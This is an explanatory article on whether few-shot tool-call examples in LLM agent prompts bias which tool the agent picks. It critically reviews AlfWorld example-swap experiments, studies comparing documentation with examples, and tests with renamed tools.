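# Few-Shot Examples and Tool Choice in LLM Agents: Testing for Copying and Independent Planning

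## How examples of tool calls enter an agent's prompt, and what would count as bias

An LLM agent is a program that carries out tasks by letting a large language model call tools. A tool is a function, such as a file search, which the model receives as a name, a description and a list of arguments. To show the model what a good call looks like, many developers also put a few solved tasks in the prompt, together with the tool calls that solve them. These are usually called few-shot examples, and sometimes demonstrations or exemplars. They may also push the agent towards the tools they contain, which is a problem when the next task needs a different one.

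An office agent has four tools: `web_search`, `file_search`, `calendar_lookup` and `send_email`. An employee asks it for the refund rules in the company handbook. The handbook is in the company's files, so the right tool is `file_search`. But the only example in the prompt answers a question about exchange rates using `web_search`. If the agent searches the web, it may well return another company's refund policy. The example could have caused this mistake, but so could several other things.

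### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows, and most agents work in roughly the same way. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool definitions and the user's request. The model then generates either a final answer or a tool call. The call is structured text, here something like `file_search(query="refund policy")`, and the harness, not the model, executes it. The harness appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating the cycle until the model produces a message to the user instead of another call. For the handbook question, two passes might be enough, one to request the search and one to answer from the passage it returned.

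Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* names the user's request and the tool's description as the two inputs to the decision to make a call. Anthropic's *Define tools* adds that prompting still influences which tool the model picks under the default setting. Because examples are part of the prompt, they could make that choice worse.

The prompt also grows. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the entire old one, including earlier tool calls, until the conversation gets so long that the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Manus' *Context Engineering for AI Agents* gives an average input-to-output ratio of around 100 to 1 for the company's agent, counted in tokens (the word fragments that models process). So when the model writes its tenth call, its context (everything it receives as input) already contains nine of its own calls, in much the same format as a developer's worked example.

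### Where example calls appear

The oldest place for examples of tool calls is the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top. Hugging Face's *Custom Tools and Prompts* documents an early agent whose prompt had four parts: an introduction, the tool descriptions, a set of solved tasks, and the user's request, written as an unfinished example. One solved task was to translate a French question into English and then put it to an image-reading tool. Another was to find the oldest person in a document and then generate a picture. The user's request was followed by the words "I will use the following", and the model continued from there. The design openly relied on imitation. Its developers described language models as "extremely good at recognizing patterns in a prompt" and repeating them with new data.

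The default prompt in smolagents, a later Hugging Face library, adds a warning about its examples. The prompt, which Hugging Face's *Building good agents* reproduces, introduces the worked tasks as using "notional tools" and afterwards warns the model that it might not have those tools. Presumably somebody had seen a model call a tool that appeared only in an example. SWE-agent, a coding agent from Princeton, instead began every run with a demonstration of how to solve a sample issue, according to Princeton NLP's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Princeton NLP's *Changing the demonstrations* explains that the demonstration was a completed trajectory, which is the full sequence of an agent's steps on one task.

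Developers can also present examples as invented earlier turns of the conversation. They write a fake user message, a fake reply containing a tool call, and a fake tool result, and put all three before the real request. *Few-shot prompting*, a guide from the makers of the popular agent framework LangChain, presents this as the alternative to pasting examples into the system prompt as a string. Some models reject a tool call without a result after it, so developers sometimes add dummy results, which LangChain warns can make certain models perform worse. The guide suggests labelling the fake speakers, for instance as "example_user". Without a label, nothing in the format distinguishes an invented call from one the agent made.

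Sample inputs are a narrower kind of example. Anthropic lets developers attach an optional field, `input_examples`, to a tool's definition. Each entry is a valid set of arguments for that one tool, and it enters the prompt beside the tool's schema, the formal list of its arguments. One sample input for a weather tool might pair a city with a temperature unit, and another might leave the unit out to show that it is optional. Sample inputs don't include a task or a competing tool, so they are poorly suited to teaching an agent when to use a tool. This should also limit how much they can bias the choice between tools, though if only one tool in four has them, that tool's definition stands out.

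Finally, the harness can retrieve records of past runs and add them to the prompt. *Generative to Agentic AI* (Schneider, 2025) describes agents that adapt by adding their own past actions, reasoning and observations to their input. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) includes reflections, extracted insights and reusable workflows among the forms these records take. Systems commonly retrieve the examples most similar to the current request, and LangChain reports that this generally gives the best performance. Because similar requests usually need the same tool, an agent that blindly copied its retrieved examples would be right most of the time, which makes bias harder to study.

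### In-context learning

All four devices depend on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights, the numbers set by training. Researchers first showed this ability systematically in GPT-3. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) gives the standard example of a model that sees a few English–French word pairs in its prompt and then translates a new word. In the notation of *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025), the prompt combines an instruction *I*, a set of *K* solved pairs (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) and a new input *x*, and the model supplies the missing answer. Results depend heavily on the choice and order of the pairs, and can range from nearly random to as good as those of a model with extra training on the task. Why in-context learning works is still largely unknown. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn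 and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation by showing that running one block of a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) with the examples in the prompt is mathematically equivalent to running it without them after a small, specific adjustment to some of its weights. On this account, an example acts somewhat like training whose effect lasts only as long as the prompt does.

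A set of examples can fit more than one pattern, so a model may follow the wrong one. *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (2024) uses a task in which the examples pair words with their number of vowels. For "Florida" the answer is 3, but models sometimes output 1 or 2, which are the answers for words in the examples. The model has learned that the answer should be a small number, but it has copied one from the examples. Some models are more prone to this than others, and *From Copying to Composition* (2026) places them on a range from high-copy to low-copy.

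### What an example may properly change

Developers intend much of the influence that examples have. An example can show the syntax of a call. According to the Hugging Face reference for smolagents 1.26.0, the marker that separates an action from the surrounding text should match the example in the system prompt, because otherwise the harness will fail to find the call. Examples can also show conventions for arguments, such as date formats, and when to stop. An example that ends with an answer after one successful search discourages the agent from running a second, unnecessary search.

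Examples are probably less necessary for teaching call syntax than they used to be. OpenAI now inserts tool definitions in a format it has trained the model on. OpenAI's *Function calling* recommends examples mainly for recurring failures and notes that they may hurt the performance of reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). If a model already knows how to write a call, an example has less to teach it, but the example's incidental features are still in the prompt.

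Sometimes an example should even determine the content of a call. LangChain's *How to use few-shot prompting with tool calling* gives GPT-4o a calculator and asks for "3 🦜 12", where the parrot is an invented operator. The model multiplies when it has no examples, but divides after two invented turns in which the parrot means division. It was right to copy the argument `divide` from the examples, because nothing else in the prompt defines the symbol.

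The same can hold for the choice of tool. If the office agent's example had shown a file search returning a notice that the handbook is now on a public website, it would make sense for the agent to search the web. An example's influence on tool choice is bias only when the feature that causes it is irrelevant to the task, as when the example is about exchange rates and contains no information about where the company keeps its handbook.

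### Defining the bias

Tool-choice bias from examples is a change in which tool the agent picks, caused by features of the examples that have no bearing on the task. To detect a change one needs something to compare with, and here a neighbouring line of work is useful. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, studied what happens when an agent's stored memories of a user's private habits leak into its professional work. A user who skims novels has given no reason to choose quick over comprehensive validation before a large catalogue merge. The researchers ran 105 such scenarios with no memories, with neutral memories, and with memories that expressed the irrelevant trait. In each run they took the share of critical arguments that had flipped from their no-memory value to a worse one. Their measure of drift is the difference

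Δ = *r*(biased) − *r*(neutral),

where *r* is that share averaged over runs. Across eight models *r* lay between 0.38 and 0.83 with biased memories and between 0.05 and 0.12 with neutral ones. The team had tuned the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible, so these are worst-case figures. They also concern argument values in memory-laden prompts, and don't measure tool choice or few-shot examples at all. The design is what carries over. Subtracting the neutral condition removes whatever effect comes from simply having more text in the prompt.

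Suppose, with invented numbers, that the office agent calls `web_search` for the handbook question in 10 of 100 runs when its prompt contains no example. This is its baseline preference. It makes the same call in 12 of 100 runs with an unrelated example, such as one that converts miles to kilometres using a tool the agent does not have, and in 40 of 100 runs with the exchange-rate example. The bias is the difference between the two example conditions, 28 percentage points. Attributing all 40 wrong calls to the exchange-rate example would overstate the bias, because the agent makes some wrong calls without it.

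### Three levels of copying

Copying means reusing something because it appears in the context, whether or not the task calls for it. From smallest to largest, an agent can copy an argument value, a tool, or a whole sequence of calls. The office agent might correctly choose `file_search` but restrict the search to documents from 2024 because the exchange-rate example had asked for 2024 figures. If it copies the tool, it calls `web_search` instead. If the example had gone on to email the exchange rate to a colleague, an agent copying the whole sequence might find the right page of the handbook and then email it to someone without being asked.

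An evaluation that checks only the name of the first tool would pass both the agent with the stray date and the agent with the stray email. Errors at the different levels are fairly easy to separate in a log. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) automatically sorts errors from complete execution traces into distinct categories, including functions that do not exist, mismatched arguments, calls in the wrong order and mistakes in tracking state. In every model it tested, more than 66% of failures came from trying to use a value the model did not yet have. But those categories don't show whether an error was copied from an example, because an agent can get the order of its calls wrong with no example in its prompt.

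### Independent planning, and why a correct call does not show it

"Planning" suggests something going on inside the model, which is hard to observe. A definition in terms of behaviour is easier to test. Write P(*a* | *q*, *D*, *h*, *E*) for the probability that the agent picks tool *a*, given the task *q*, the tool documentation *D*, the results so far *h* and the examples *E*. The agent plans independently if

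P(*a* | *q*, *D*, *h*, *E*) = P(*a* | *q*, *D*, *h*, *E*′)

for every tool *a* and every alternative set of examples *E*′ that differs from *E* only in ways irrelevant to the task. The choice must also respond when the task, the documentation or the results change in a way that matters. Without that second condition, an agent that called `file_search` on every occasion would qualify. The definition is about probabilities because the same prompt can produce different calls on different runs. It is also fairly undemanding about what happens inside: a model with no foresight whatever could satisfy it.

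A single correct call is very weak evidence of whether the definition holds. If the office agent's example had shown `file_search` and the agent then called `file_search`, it could have been either copying or planning. *LMAct* (2024), a benchmark of learning from demonstrations, includes a deliberately extreme case. The researchers gave models a recorded episode and then replayed the same episode as the test, so a model could match every action by finding its place in the record, or even just by counting steps.

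If the example shows `web_search` and the agent still calls `file_search`, that is better evidence of planning, because the agent did not copy the tool on this run. But it may only have matched the wording of the request to a tool description, which is much cruder than planning. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that the strongest predictor of which tool a model selects is the similarity in meaning between the request and the tool's description, and "handbook" is close to "files". Wording alone can change which tool an agent chooses. Hugging Face's early agent chose an image segmentation tool for "Show me a tree" and the image generator for "Create an image of a tree". A wrong call to `web_search` is also hard to interpret, because an agent with a strong baseline preference for that tool would call it even with no example in the prompt.

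Researchers who study animal behaviour have the same difficulty. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) describes how they distinguish imitation, which repeats a demonstrator's actions, from emulation, which aims at the same result by whatever means suit the situation. An animal that emulates may well use the demonstrator's actions too, so seeing it succeed does not show which it is doing. To tell the two apart, researchers use the two-action task, which Dawson and Foss introduced in 1965. Half the subjects see one solution to a problem, the other half see a different solution, and the experimenter records whether each subject's choice follows what it saw. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) applied the test to an artificial agent in a simulated world, and the agent's choice matched the demonstration in all 1,000 trials. In a separate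 test, the agent kept following its demonstrator after the demonstrator began going to the wrong places, so success with a competent demonstrator would not have shown that the agent knew the way. The equivalent test for the office agent is to replace `web_search` with `calendar_lookup` in the example, leave the handbook question and the documentation unchanged, and see whether the agent's choice of tool changes.

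## Experiments that swap the examples and keep the task

Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) ran the most extensive test of this kind in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*. They gave agents tasks in a simulated household and replaced the worked examples in the prompt with examples of other household tasks. The success rate fell below 7% in all five models they compared. They concluded that the models had been retrieving similar solutions from the prompt rather than reasoning. The drop is far too large to be noise, but the swap also removed commands that the agents needed, which weakens the evidence for copying.

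### ReAct prompting

The study critiques ReAct, a widely used prompting method that Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). In a ReAct example, written thoughts alternate with actions. ReAct enlarges the agent's action set from *A*, the actions that the environment accepts, to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the set of all possible texts. A thought from *L* changes nothing in the environment, but it stays in the context and can influence the next action.

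One of their tests was AlfWorld, a text game set in a household. It has six types of task: put an object somewhere, put two objects somewhere, examine an object under a lamp, and clean, heat or cool an object before putting it somewhere. The agent types commands such as `go to fridge 1` and reads what happens. These commands serve as tools, but the ReAct prompt doesn't document them. The prompt consists of a two-sentence introduction, two solved games and the new game, so the model can see how to write a command only from the examples.

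Both examples always came from the same task type as the test. In one, the agent must put a clean lettuce on the dining table. It writes that it must find a lettuce, clean it and put it on the table. It then looks in the fridge, finds the lettuce on the table, enters `clean lettuce 1 with sinkbasin 1`, and puts it back. An agent told to clean a mug could do much of its task by repeating these steps with "mug" in place of "lettuce".

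Yao and colleagues annotated three games of each type and built six prompts for each type from ordered pairs of those games. With Google's PaLM, success on 134 games ranged from 48% to 71% across the prompts, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. They described the method as robust to prompt selection, but they tested only a narrow range of prompts, none of which contained an example from another task type.

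### The swaps

Bhambri and colleagues left the games alone and changed only the examples. Their first version, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024), covered AlfWorld. The journal version of May 2025 added more models and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Two GPT-3.5 models played all 134 AlfWorld games. Two versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played 60, ten of each type, because of the cost. There were six changes to the examples:

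- Synonyms: the researchers made 36 changes to the names of objects and places, such as "refrigerator" for "fridge". The test game kept its own names.
- New goals: the destination in the example never matched the one in the test, and the example included some pointless repeated steps.
- Optimal: the agent in the example went straight to the object without searching.
- One of each type: the prompt contained six examples, with the matching one last.
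- One mismatched: an example from another task type came before a matching one.
- Both mismatched: neither example came from the type in the test.

The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo (134 games) | GPT-3.5-Instruct (134 games) | GPT-4-0314 (60 games) | GPT-4-0613 (60 games) | Claude 3 Opus (60 games) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
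| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 10 | 50 |
| New goals | 30 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 20 | 46.6 |
| Optimal | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| One of each type | 32 | prompt too long | 23.3 | 23.3 | 50 |
| One mismatched | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 20 | 60 |
| Both mismatched | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

With two mismatched examples, Claude won 4 games, down from 34. Bhambri and colleagues write that a single mismatched example significantly reduces performance, but this is clearly true only of GPT-3.5-Instruct, which went from 68 wins to 24. GPT-4-0613 won four fewer games. Claude won two more, which is no real difference in a sample of 60.

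The researchers argued that a reasoning agent's performance should not depend on which search strategy its examples show. With the optimal examples, three models did somewhat worse, which might mean they had been relying on the examples to learn how to search. Both versions of GPT-4 doubled their scores. Perhaps GPT-4 could already search without help and benefited from a shorter prompt, but nobody has tested this.

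The printed prompt for the synonym condition shows that the replacement also altered parts of words, so "open" became "oballpointpen" and "potato" became "saucepanato". An agent that followed the example would have entered `oballpointpen refrigerator 1`, which the game does not accept. GPT-3.5-Turbo's fall to 1.6% may therefore result from the corrupted command, so it is weak evidence of how models handle synonyms.

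The swap with new goals comes closest of all the swaps to testing for bias as defined above, because it changes features irrelevant to the task and keeps the commands the same. Its largest effects were drops from 34 wins to 28 for Claude and from 68 to 57 for GPT-3.5-Instruct, which are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-3.5-Instruct's standard score also differed between versions of the study, at 44.7% in the 2024 version and 50.7% in the journal version. The paper's confidence intervals match samples of 100 games, so they are too narrow for the models that played 60.

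### Changing the thoughts

Part of the case for retrieval rests on ruling out Yao and colleagues' explanation, which credited ReAct's success to its thoughts. Bhambri and colleagues altered the thoughts in the examples but kept the task type the same. Moving all the thoughts to the start of each example raised the scores of all four GPT models by 11 to 20 percentage points. Reversing the order of the steps within the thoughts made little difference to most models.

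A placebo version of the prompt replaced every thought in the examples with advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. The success rate rose from 27.6% to 30% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 26.7% to 36.6% for GPT-4-0613, but fell from 50.7% to 41% for GPT-3.5-Instruct. Adding failed actions to the examples, such as trying to put down an object before picking it up, raised GPT-4-0613 to 60%. With no thoughts in the examples, the same model scored 70%. The thoughts were therefore hardly the source of the GPT models' success, and they seem to have hurt GPT-4-0613's performance.

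Claude does not fit this account. The placebo cut its score from 56.6% to 30%, so the content of the thoughts probably did affect its performance. For the other models, the result shows that the thoughts are dispensable, but not whether the models copy the remaining actions or learn the rules of the game from them.

The WebShop results don't help much either, because Bhambri and colleagues varied only the thoughts there and never swapped the example for an unrelated one. ReAct's scores were also too low to fall much further. It scored between 1% and 7%, depending on the model, while Yao and colleagues had reported 40% for PaLM. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that their random sample of shopping requests may have had less in common with the example. But a close match can't explain the earlier score, because Yao and colleagues used a single example, the purchase of a citrus deodorant, for 500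 different requests.

### Missing commands or copied plans

Bhambri and colleagues call the models' behavior "approximate retrieval", meaning that a model finds a similar solved task in its prompt and adapts the solution. On this view, a mismatched example could lead an agent to follow the wrong plan, such as heating an apple that it was only supposed to put on a table. But an agent with a good plan would also fail if it didn't know the command for one of the steps.

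The study's appendix lists which task type replaced which, so readers can check for missing commands. In AlfWorld, cleaning, heating and cooling each have their own command, and switching on a lamp requires `use`.

| Type of the test task | Type of both examples | Necessary command absent from the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Put | Examine | `put` |
| Clean | Cool | `clean` |
| Heat | Put | `heat` |
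| Cool | Put two | `cool` |
| Examine | Clean | `use` |
| Put two | Heat | none |

In five of the six task types, the examples lacked a command that the agent needs to finish. Only 17 of the 134 games are of the remaining type, according to the breakdown in *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026). An agent that planned perfectly but never guessed an unfamiliar command could therefore win at most 12.7% of the full set, or 16.7% of the set of 60. Every score in the "both mismatched" row is below that limit. One would expect a drop of roughly this size even without copying.

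Some of the commands should have been easy to guess. For example, an agent that has seen `cool mug 1 with fridge 1` might well try `clean mug 1 with sinkbasin 1`. Evidently the agents either rarely did this or failed for another reason when they did. Missing commands therefore probably don't explain all of the failures, but the success rates don't show how much they leave unexplained.

In one published transcript, the task was to put a pencil on a shelf, but both examples were about examining objects under a lamp. The agent wrote that it needed to find a pencil and put it on a shelf, and it found one on a desk. It then went from shelf to shelf, wrote that it had found no place for the pencil, and eventually noted that no household members were available to help. Nothing in the printed thoughts suggests that it was trying to follow the lamp examples. It appears to have had the right plan but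 lacked the `put` command, though written thoughts don't always reflect what drives a model's actions. The agent also failed this task with matching examples, after a similar search of the shelves, which complicates this explanation.

Two smaller tests avoid the problem of missing commands because the test task either repeats the example task or is part of it. When the examples showed how to put one object somewhere and the test required putting two, GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9%, even though the agent only had to do the same thing twice. When the examples showed how to heat an object and then put it somewhere, and the test required only putting, the success rate fell from 18% to 0%.

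These results are better evidence for copying than the main table. Copying the one-object plan could explain the 9%, because an agent that did so would put down the first object and stop, but an agent that lost track of its progress after the first object would fail in the same way. In the heating test, an agent could copy the heating step and still succeed, since an apple that has been in the microwave can still go on the table. An agent that kept trying to heat a pencil would fail. The study reports only success, not how often the agents tried to heat things, so we can't tell whether they copied that step. Both tests also used a single model, and the full set contains only 24 one-object games and 17 two-object games.

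The condition with one example of each type is some evidence that mismatched examples don't strongly influence agents' plans. Five of the six examples were mismatched, yet the four models that could fit the prompt scored about as well as with standard ReAct. If an irrelevant example reliably led agents to the wrong plan, five such examples should have noticeably lowered the scores. The evidence is not decisive because the matching example always came last, an order the researchers had found worked best for GPT-3.5-Turbo. A model that simply copied the last example would also have done well.

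There was also no condition without examples, so the results can't show whether mismatched examples made the agents worse than having none or merely failed to help. In the notation of the previous section, the tool documentation *D* was empty and the examples *E* had to take its place. Swapping the examples removed information directly relevant to the task, so even an agent that planned independently would have been right to behave differently. A fairer test would list every command in the prompt and then swap the examples.

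### Similar tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full set of swaps on the leading agents of 2025 or 2026. The five models in the main table came out between March 2023 and March 2024, and agents have changed a great deal since. Bhambri and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, but it scored zero in AlfWorld under every condition, including standard ReAct, because it surrounded its commands with explanations that the game could not process. Newer models can have the same problem. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* reports no ReAct scores for Gemini-2.5-Flash or DeepSeek-R1 because both kept producing malformed commands. A zero like GPT-4o's reflects a mismatch between the model's output and the game, and should not be counted as a failure to plan.

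The closest thing to a replication is an experiment by Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*. They divided the AlfWorld task types into an "easy" and a "hard" group and retrieved examples from one group or the other. Unlike ReAct's prompts, theirs included a template for every command, so the model had the syntax even without examples. Ministral 3-8B, a small open model, solved none of the hard tasks without examples, 11.5% with two examples from the easy group, and 47.0% with two from the hard group.

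This gap shows that missing syntax can't be the only reason matching examples work better, at least for a small model. But mismatched examples did no harm compared with having none. On the easy tasks, success rose from 8.2% without examples to 39.7% with examples from the hard group, not far below the 47.3% with matching ones. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that mismatched examples still help with formatting actions and breaking a task into parts, but often lack the strategy that later steps require. The agent would then be failing because it learned too little from the example, rather than because it copied too much.

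If a model scores close to zero without examples, it is hard to tell whether examples harm it, because its score can hardly fall. Newer models score higher without examples. *ReflexGrad* (2025), which proposes a way to recover from failures, reports that GPT-5 and the small Qwen-3-8B each solved between a third and a half of the 134 games zero-shot. If the prompt listed all the commands and irrelevant examples still pushed such a model below its zero-shot score, that would be much better evidence of harm than anything in the original study.

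The result of such an experiment would still be evidence about whether the agent succeeded, not about which action it chose. AlfWorld is particularly weak here because an agent can score well by following a routine. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a fixed search order, combined with one observed fact about each container, is enough to solve the benchmark.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Not to Imitate*, measured the choice of tool directly. They studied agents that store "skills", short descriptions of procedures that worked on past tasks, and retrieve them for new ones. They picked out cases in which a retrieved skill resembled the current task but called for the wrong tool. Just before the model wrote the name of a tool, they compared the scores (logits) that it gave to the possible first tokens of that name:

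*m* = max ℓ(wrong tools) − max ℓ(correct tool or no call).

A positive margin *m* means that the model prefers a wrong tool. In these cases, *m* was 7.31 with no skills in the prompt and 10.71 with two, so the models already preferred a wrong tool and the skills strengthened that preference. Adding notes on when each skill applies and what to avoid reduced *m* to 2.26.

This is closer to tool-choice bias than anything in the AlfWorld experiments, since no missing command can explain why the model's preference shifted toward a wrong tool. However, the skills were summaries of procedures, not worked examples with real calls, and the wording and length of the prompt also had large effects. When the researchers lengthened the skills with neutral padding or extra procedural text, the margin dropped to 6.60 and 5.14, below its value with no skills. The rise to 10.71 therefore depends on the comparison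 with an empty memory, and a comparison with irrelevant skills of the same length would have been more informative. An overall success rate would have missed the effect, since the same kind of skills raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B on BFCL, a benchmark of tool calling, from 43.5% to 46.75%.

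## Examples compared with documentation, on tools the model has not seen

The agents in the AlfWorld experiments had no tool documentation, so mismatched examples left them without commands they needed. Documentation in the prompt might supply those commands without examples. Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023) systematically compared documentation with examples in *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*. With documentation and no examples, a model did about as well as it did with examples on three benchmarks, and much better on a large set of renamed commands. Hsieh, Chen and colleagues argued for documentation partly on the grounds that a badly chosen example can bias how a model uses its tools. Their results show that examples were often unnecessary, but are much weaker evidence of bias, because the study did not record whether the model's wrong calls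 came from the examples.

### Documentation in place of examples

Most of the experiments used gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI was using in ChatGPT at the time. The model read a task and wrote a whole program of tool calls before any of them ran. The researchers included or left out a description of each tool and varied the number of worked examples from none to 16. ScienceQA consists of multiple-choice science questions, TabMWP of maths problems about tables, and NLVRv2 of statements to check against a pair of images. The table gives percentage accuracy with no worked examples.

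| Benchmark | Number of tools | Without documentation | With documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 7 | 78.25 | 79.91 |
| TabMWP | 9 | 84.13 | 92.69 |
| NLVRv2 | 20 | 0.00 | 63.40 |

The score of zero on NLVRv2 is unsurprising, because its 20 image-processing tools have their own syntax and nothing in the prompt explained it. On ScienceQA, documentation added less than two points, perhaps because names such as `Text_Detector` already describe what the tools do.

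Examples could also teach the NLVRv2 syntax, but accuracy depended heavily on which ones the researchers drew. With two random examples and no documentation, it averaged 43.1%, with a standard deviation of 16.1 points. Accuracy was 66.5% ± 1.4 with four examples, slightly better than with documentation alone, and 69.1% ± 0.1 with twelve.

Hsieh and colleagues took this spread as a sign that developers must choose examples carefully. The spread could come from bias, but it could also come from poor coverage. Two examples can show only a few of the 20 tools, so an unlucky pair may leave out the ones that most tasks need. The spread almost vanished as the number of examples grew, as one would expect if coverage were the main problem.

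"Zero-shot" also needs qualification, because the NLVRv2 documentation contained sample calls. The entry for the tool that answers questions about images, for instance, ended with three, including one that asks what color a car is. These are closer to the sample inputs described earlier than to worked tasks, but they can still influence tool choice. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that models picked a tool more often when its description included a usage example.

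Documentation can also explicitly steer the choice of tool. The ScienceQA documentation included an instruction to avoid the image captioner unless necessary, because its captions were often inaccurate. This influence isn't bias, since a tool's accuracy matters to the task.

### The renamed cloud commands

A model may already know the tools in a public benchmark. To avoid this, Hsieh and colleagues built a toolset from 200 Google Cloud commands and renamed each one so that the model could not recall it word for word. For example, `gcloud compute create NAME`, which creates a virtual machine, became `llmvm compute make NAME`. They applied the same renaming to Google's manual pages and to real examples of the commands in use.

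They then wrote 50 questions that each needed at least two commands. The manual for all 200 commands was too long for the prompt, so a simple text search compared the words of the question with the manual pages and retrieved the ten best matches. The researchers cut the retrieved text to 600 words. They scored the model's commands with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong and missing commands.

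| In the prompt | text-davinci-002 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 5 to 15 examples | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.18 to 0.19 |
| Documentation | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Documentation and 5 to 15 examples | 0.35 | 0.42 to 0.44 |

Documentation clearly outperformed examples, but the comparison was uneven because fifteen examples can show only a small share of 200 commands, whereas the text search looked for the right pages for every question. Hsieh and colleagues don't describe matching the examples to each question in this way. As in AlfWorld, a model with examples alone would often have failed because it had never seen the command it needed.

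The last row is more relevant to bias because there the model had both documentation and examples. Adding examples to the documentation lowered the scores by 0.01 to 0.03, which is within about two standard deviations across example sets and so at most a hint of harm. The choice of examples also seems to have mattered less with documentation. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the standard deviation fell from 0.06 to between 0.02 and 0.04, although the scores more than doubled.

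The researchers describe in detail one failure that apparently came from a habit the model learned in training, not from copying the prompt. The examples showed how to copy data but not how to set the port, which required the flag `--port`. The model wrote `-P`, which sets the port in `scp`, a standard Linux program for copying files. With documentation and no examples, it wrote `--port`, and it also created a topic before sending messages to it, a step the question had not mentioned.

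Hsieh and colleagues also gave gpt-3.5-turbo three newly released vision tools with only their documentation. When asked to replace a bench with a blue sofa, the model located the bench with one new tool, outlined it with another, and then called an image generator. The researchers wrote that it had "re-invented" a recent project that combines the same tools. However, the sample calls in the outlining tool's documentation ran the locating tool first and passed its result to the outlining tool. The model may have copied this pair of calls, so the demonstration is weak evidence that it planned them.

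Examples sometimes help more than documentation. *Meta-Tool* (2026) compares the same four conditions on small models. The average score across four benchmarks was 3.5 with neither, 25.5 with documentation, 42.0 with five examples, and 47.0 with both. On Gorilla, where the model must write calls to machine-learning services, the models scored 2 with documentation alone and 34 with examples alone. On InterCode, which tests shell commands, they did slightly better with documentation, scoring 50 compared with 44 with examples. Presumably the models already knew shell commands well, while on Gorilla they needed to see what form the answer had to take. A developer who removes all examples to avoid bias could therefore lose a lot of accuracy, at least with a small model.

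### Three senses of "unseen"

Papers call a tool "unseen" in three different senses, which support different conclusions.

- Absent from the examples: the prompt contains no call to the tool. In the office agent's prompt, `file_search` is unseen in this sense, but the model has surely met many file-search functions in training.
- Absent from fine-tuning: the tool did not occur in the narrower training that taught the model to call tools. *GOAT* (2025) tests fine-tuned models on services that share nothing with their fine-tuning data, including Spotify and the film database TMDB. Both have had public documentation for years, so the models had probably read about them before fine-tuning began.
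- Absent from pretraining: the tool did not occur in the huge body of text from which the model first learned. This is hard to establish when a company keeps its training data secret. Researchers can invent tools, use ones released after the training data ended, or rename old ones.

### What renaming removes

Hsieh and colleagues wanted tools absent from pretraining, so they renamed existing ones. This only partly works, because renaming removes only the exact string the model may have memorized. Their renaming was also incomplete, since they changed only the first word of `gcloud ai-platform versions create`, to `llmcloud`, and some answers included ordinary programs under their usual names.

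Renaming also doesn't change how the tools work. Google's messaging service requires a topic before anyone can send messages, and so does the renamed version. A model that had learned this from Google's manual could have produced the unmentioned step without inferring it from the documentation in its prompt.

Current models still depend surprisingly heavily on tool names. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, took about 1,000 queries and changed only the correct tool in each query's tool list. In one version they renamed the tool but kept its description, so `currency_conversion.get_rate` became `fx_historical_lookup`. In another they kept the name and reworded the description. The table shows how often, in per cent, four recent models chose a wrong or nonexistent tool without extended reasoning.

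| Model | Original tool | New name | New description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9 | 19.6 | 9.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9 | 26.7 | 10.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6 | 25.6 | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6 | 31.4 | 14.6 |

The tool still had an exact description of what it did, so a model that chose by reading carefully should have made few additional mistakes. But the test can't show whether any additional mistakes came from memory or, more simply, from the correct tool's new name being less informative than the others. The other tools in the list kept their names, so a model that had never seen any of the tools might also prefer a rival such as `currency_conversion.get_latest_rate`.

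Qi and colleagues also found evidence of habit. When they removed the tool list, six open models still tended to produce the same tool name repeatedly for a given query. The stronger this tendency was, the more often the model made errors when the tool it usually named had been replaced by an equivalent with a different name.

Studies of code suggest that both explanations are partly right. In *When Names Disappear* (2025), models sometimes reproduced memorized outputs when a program contained familiar names, and did so much less once the names were obscured. But *ALIAS* (2026) reports that renaming lowered correctness by 4.9 percentage points even on tasks the model had never seen, so a fall in accuracy after renaming does not prove memorization.

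The size of the fall also varies greatly between tasks. When *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced function names with "func" and a number, agents did slightly worse on one dataset and failed badly on two others.

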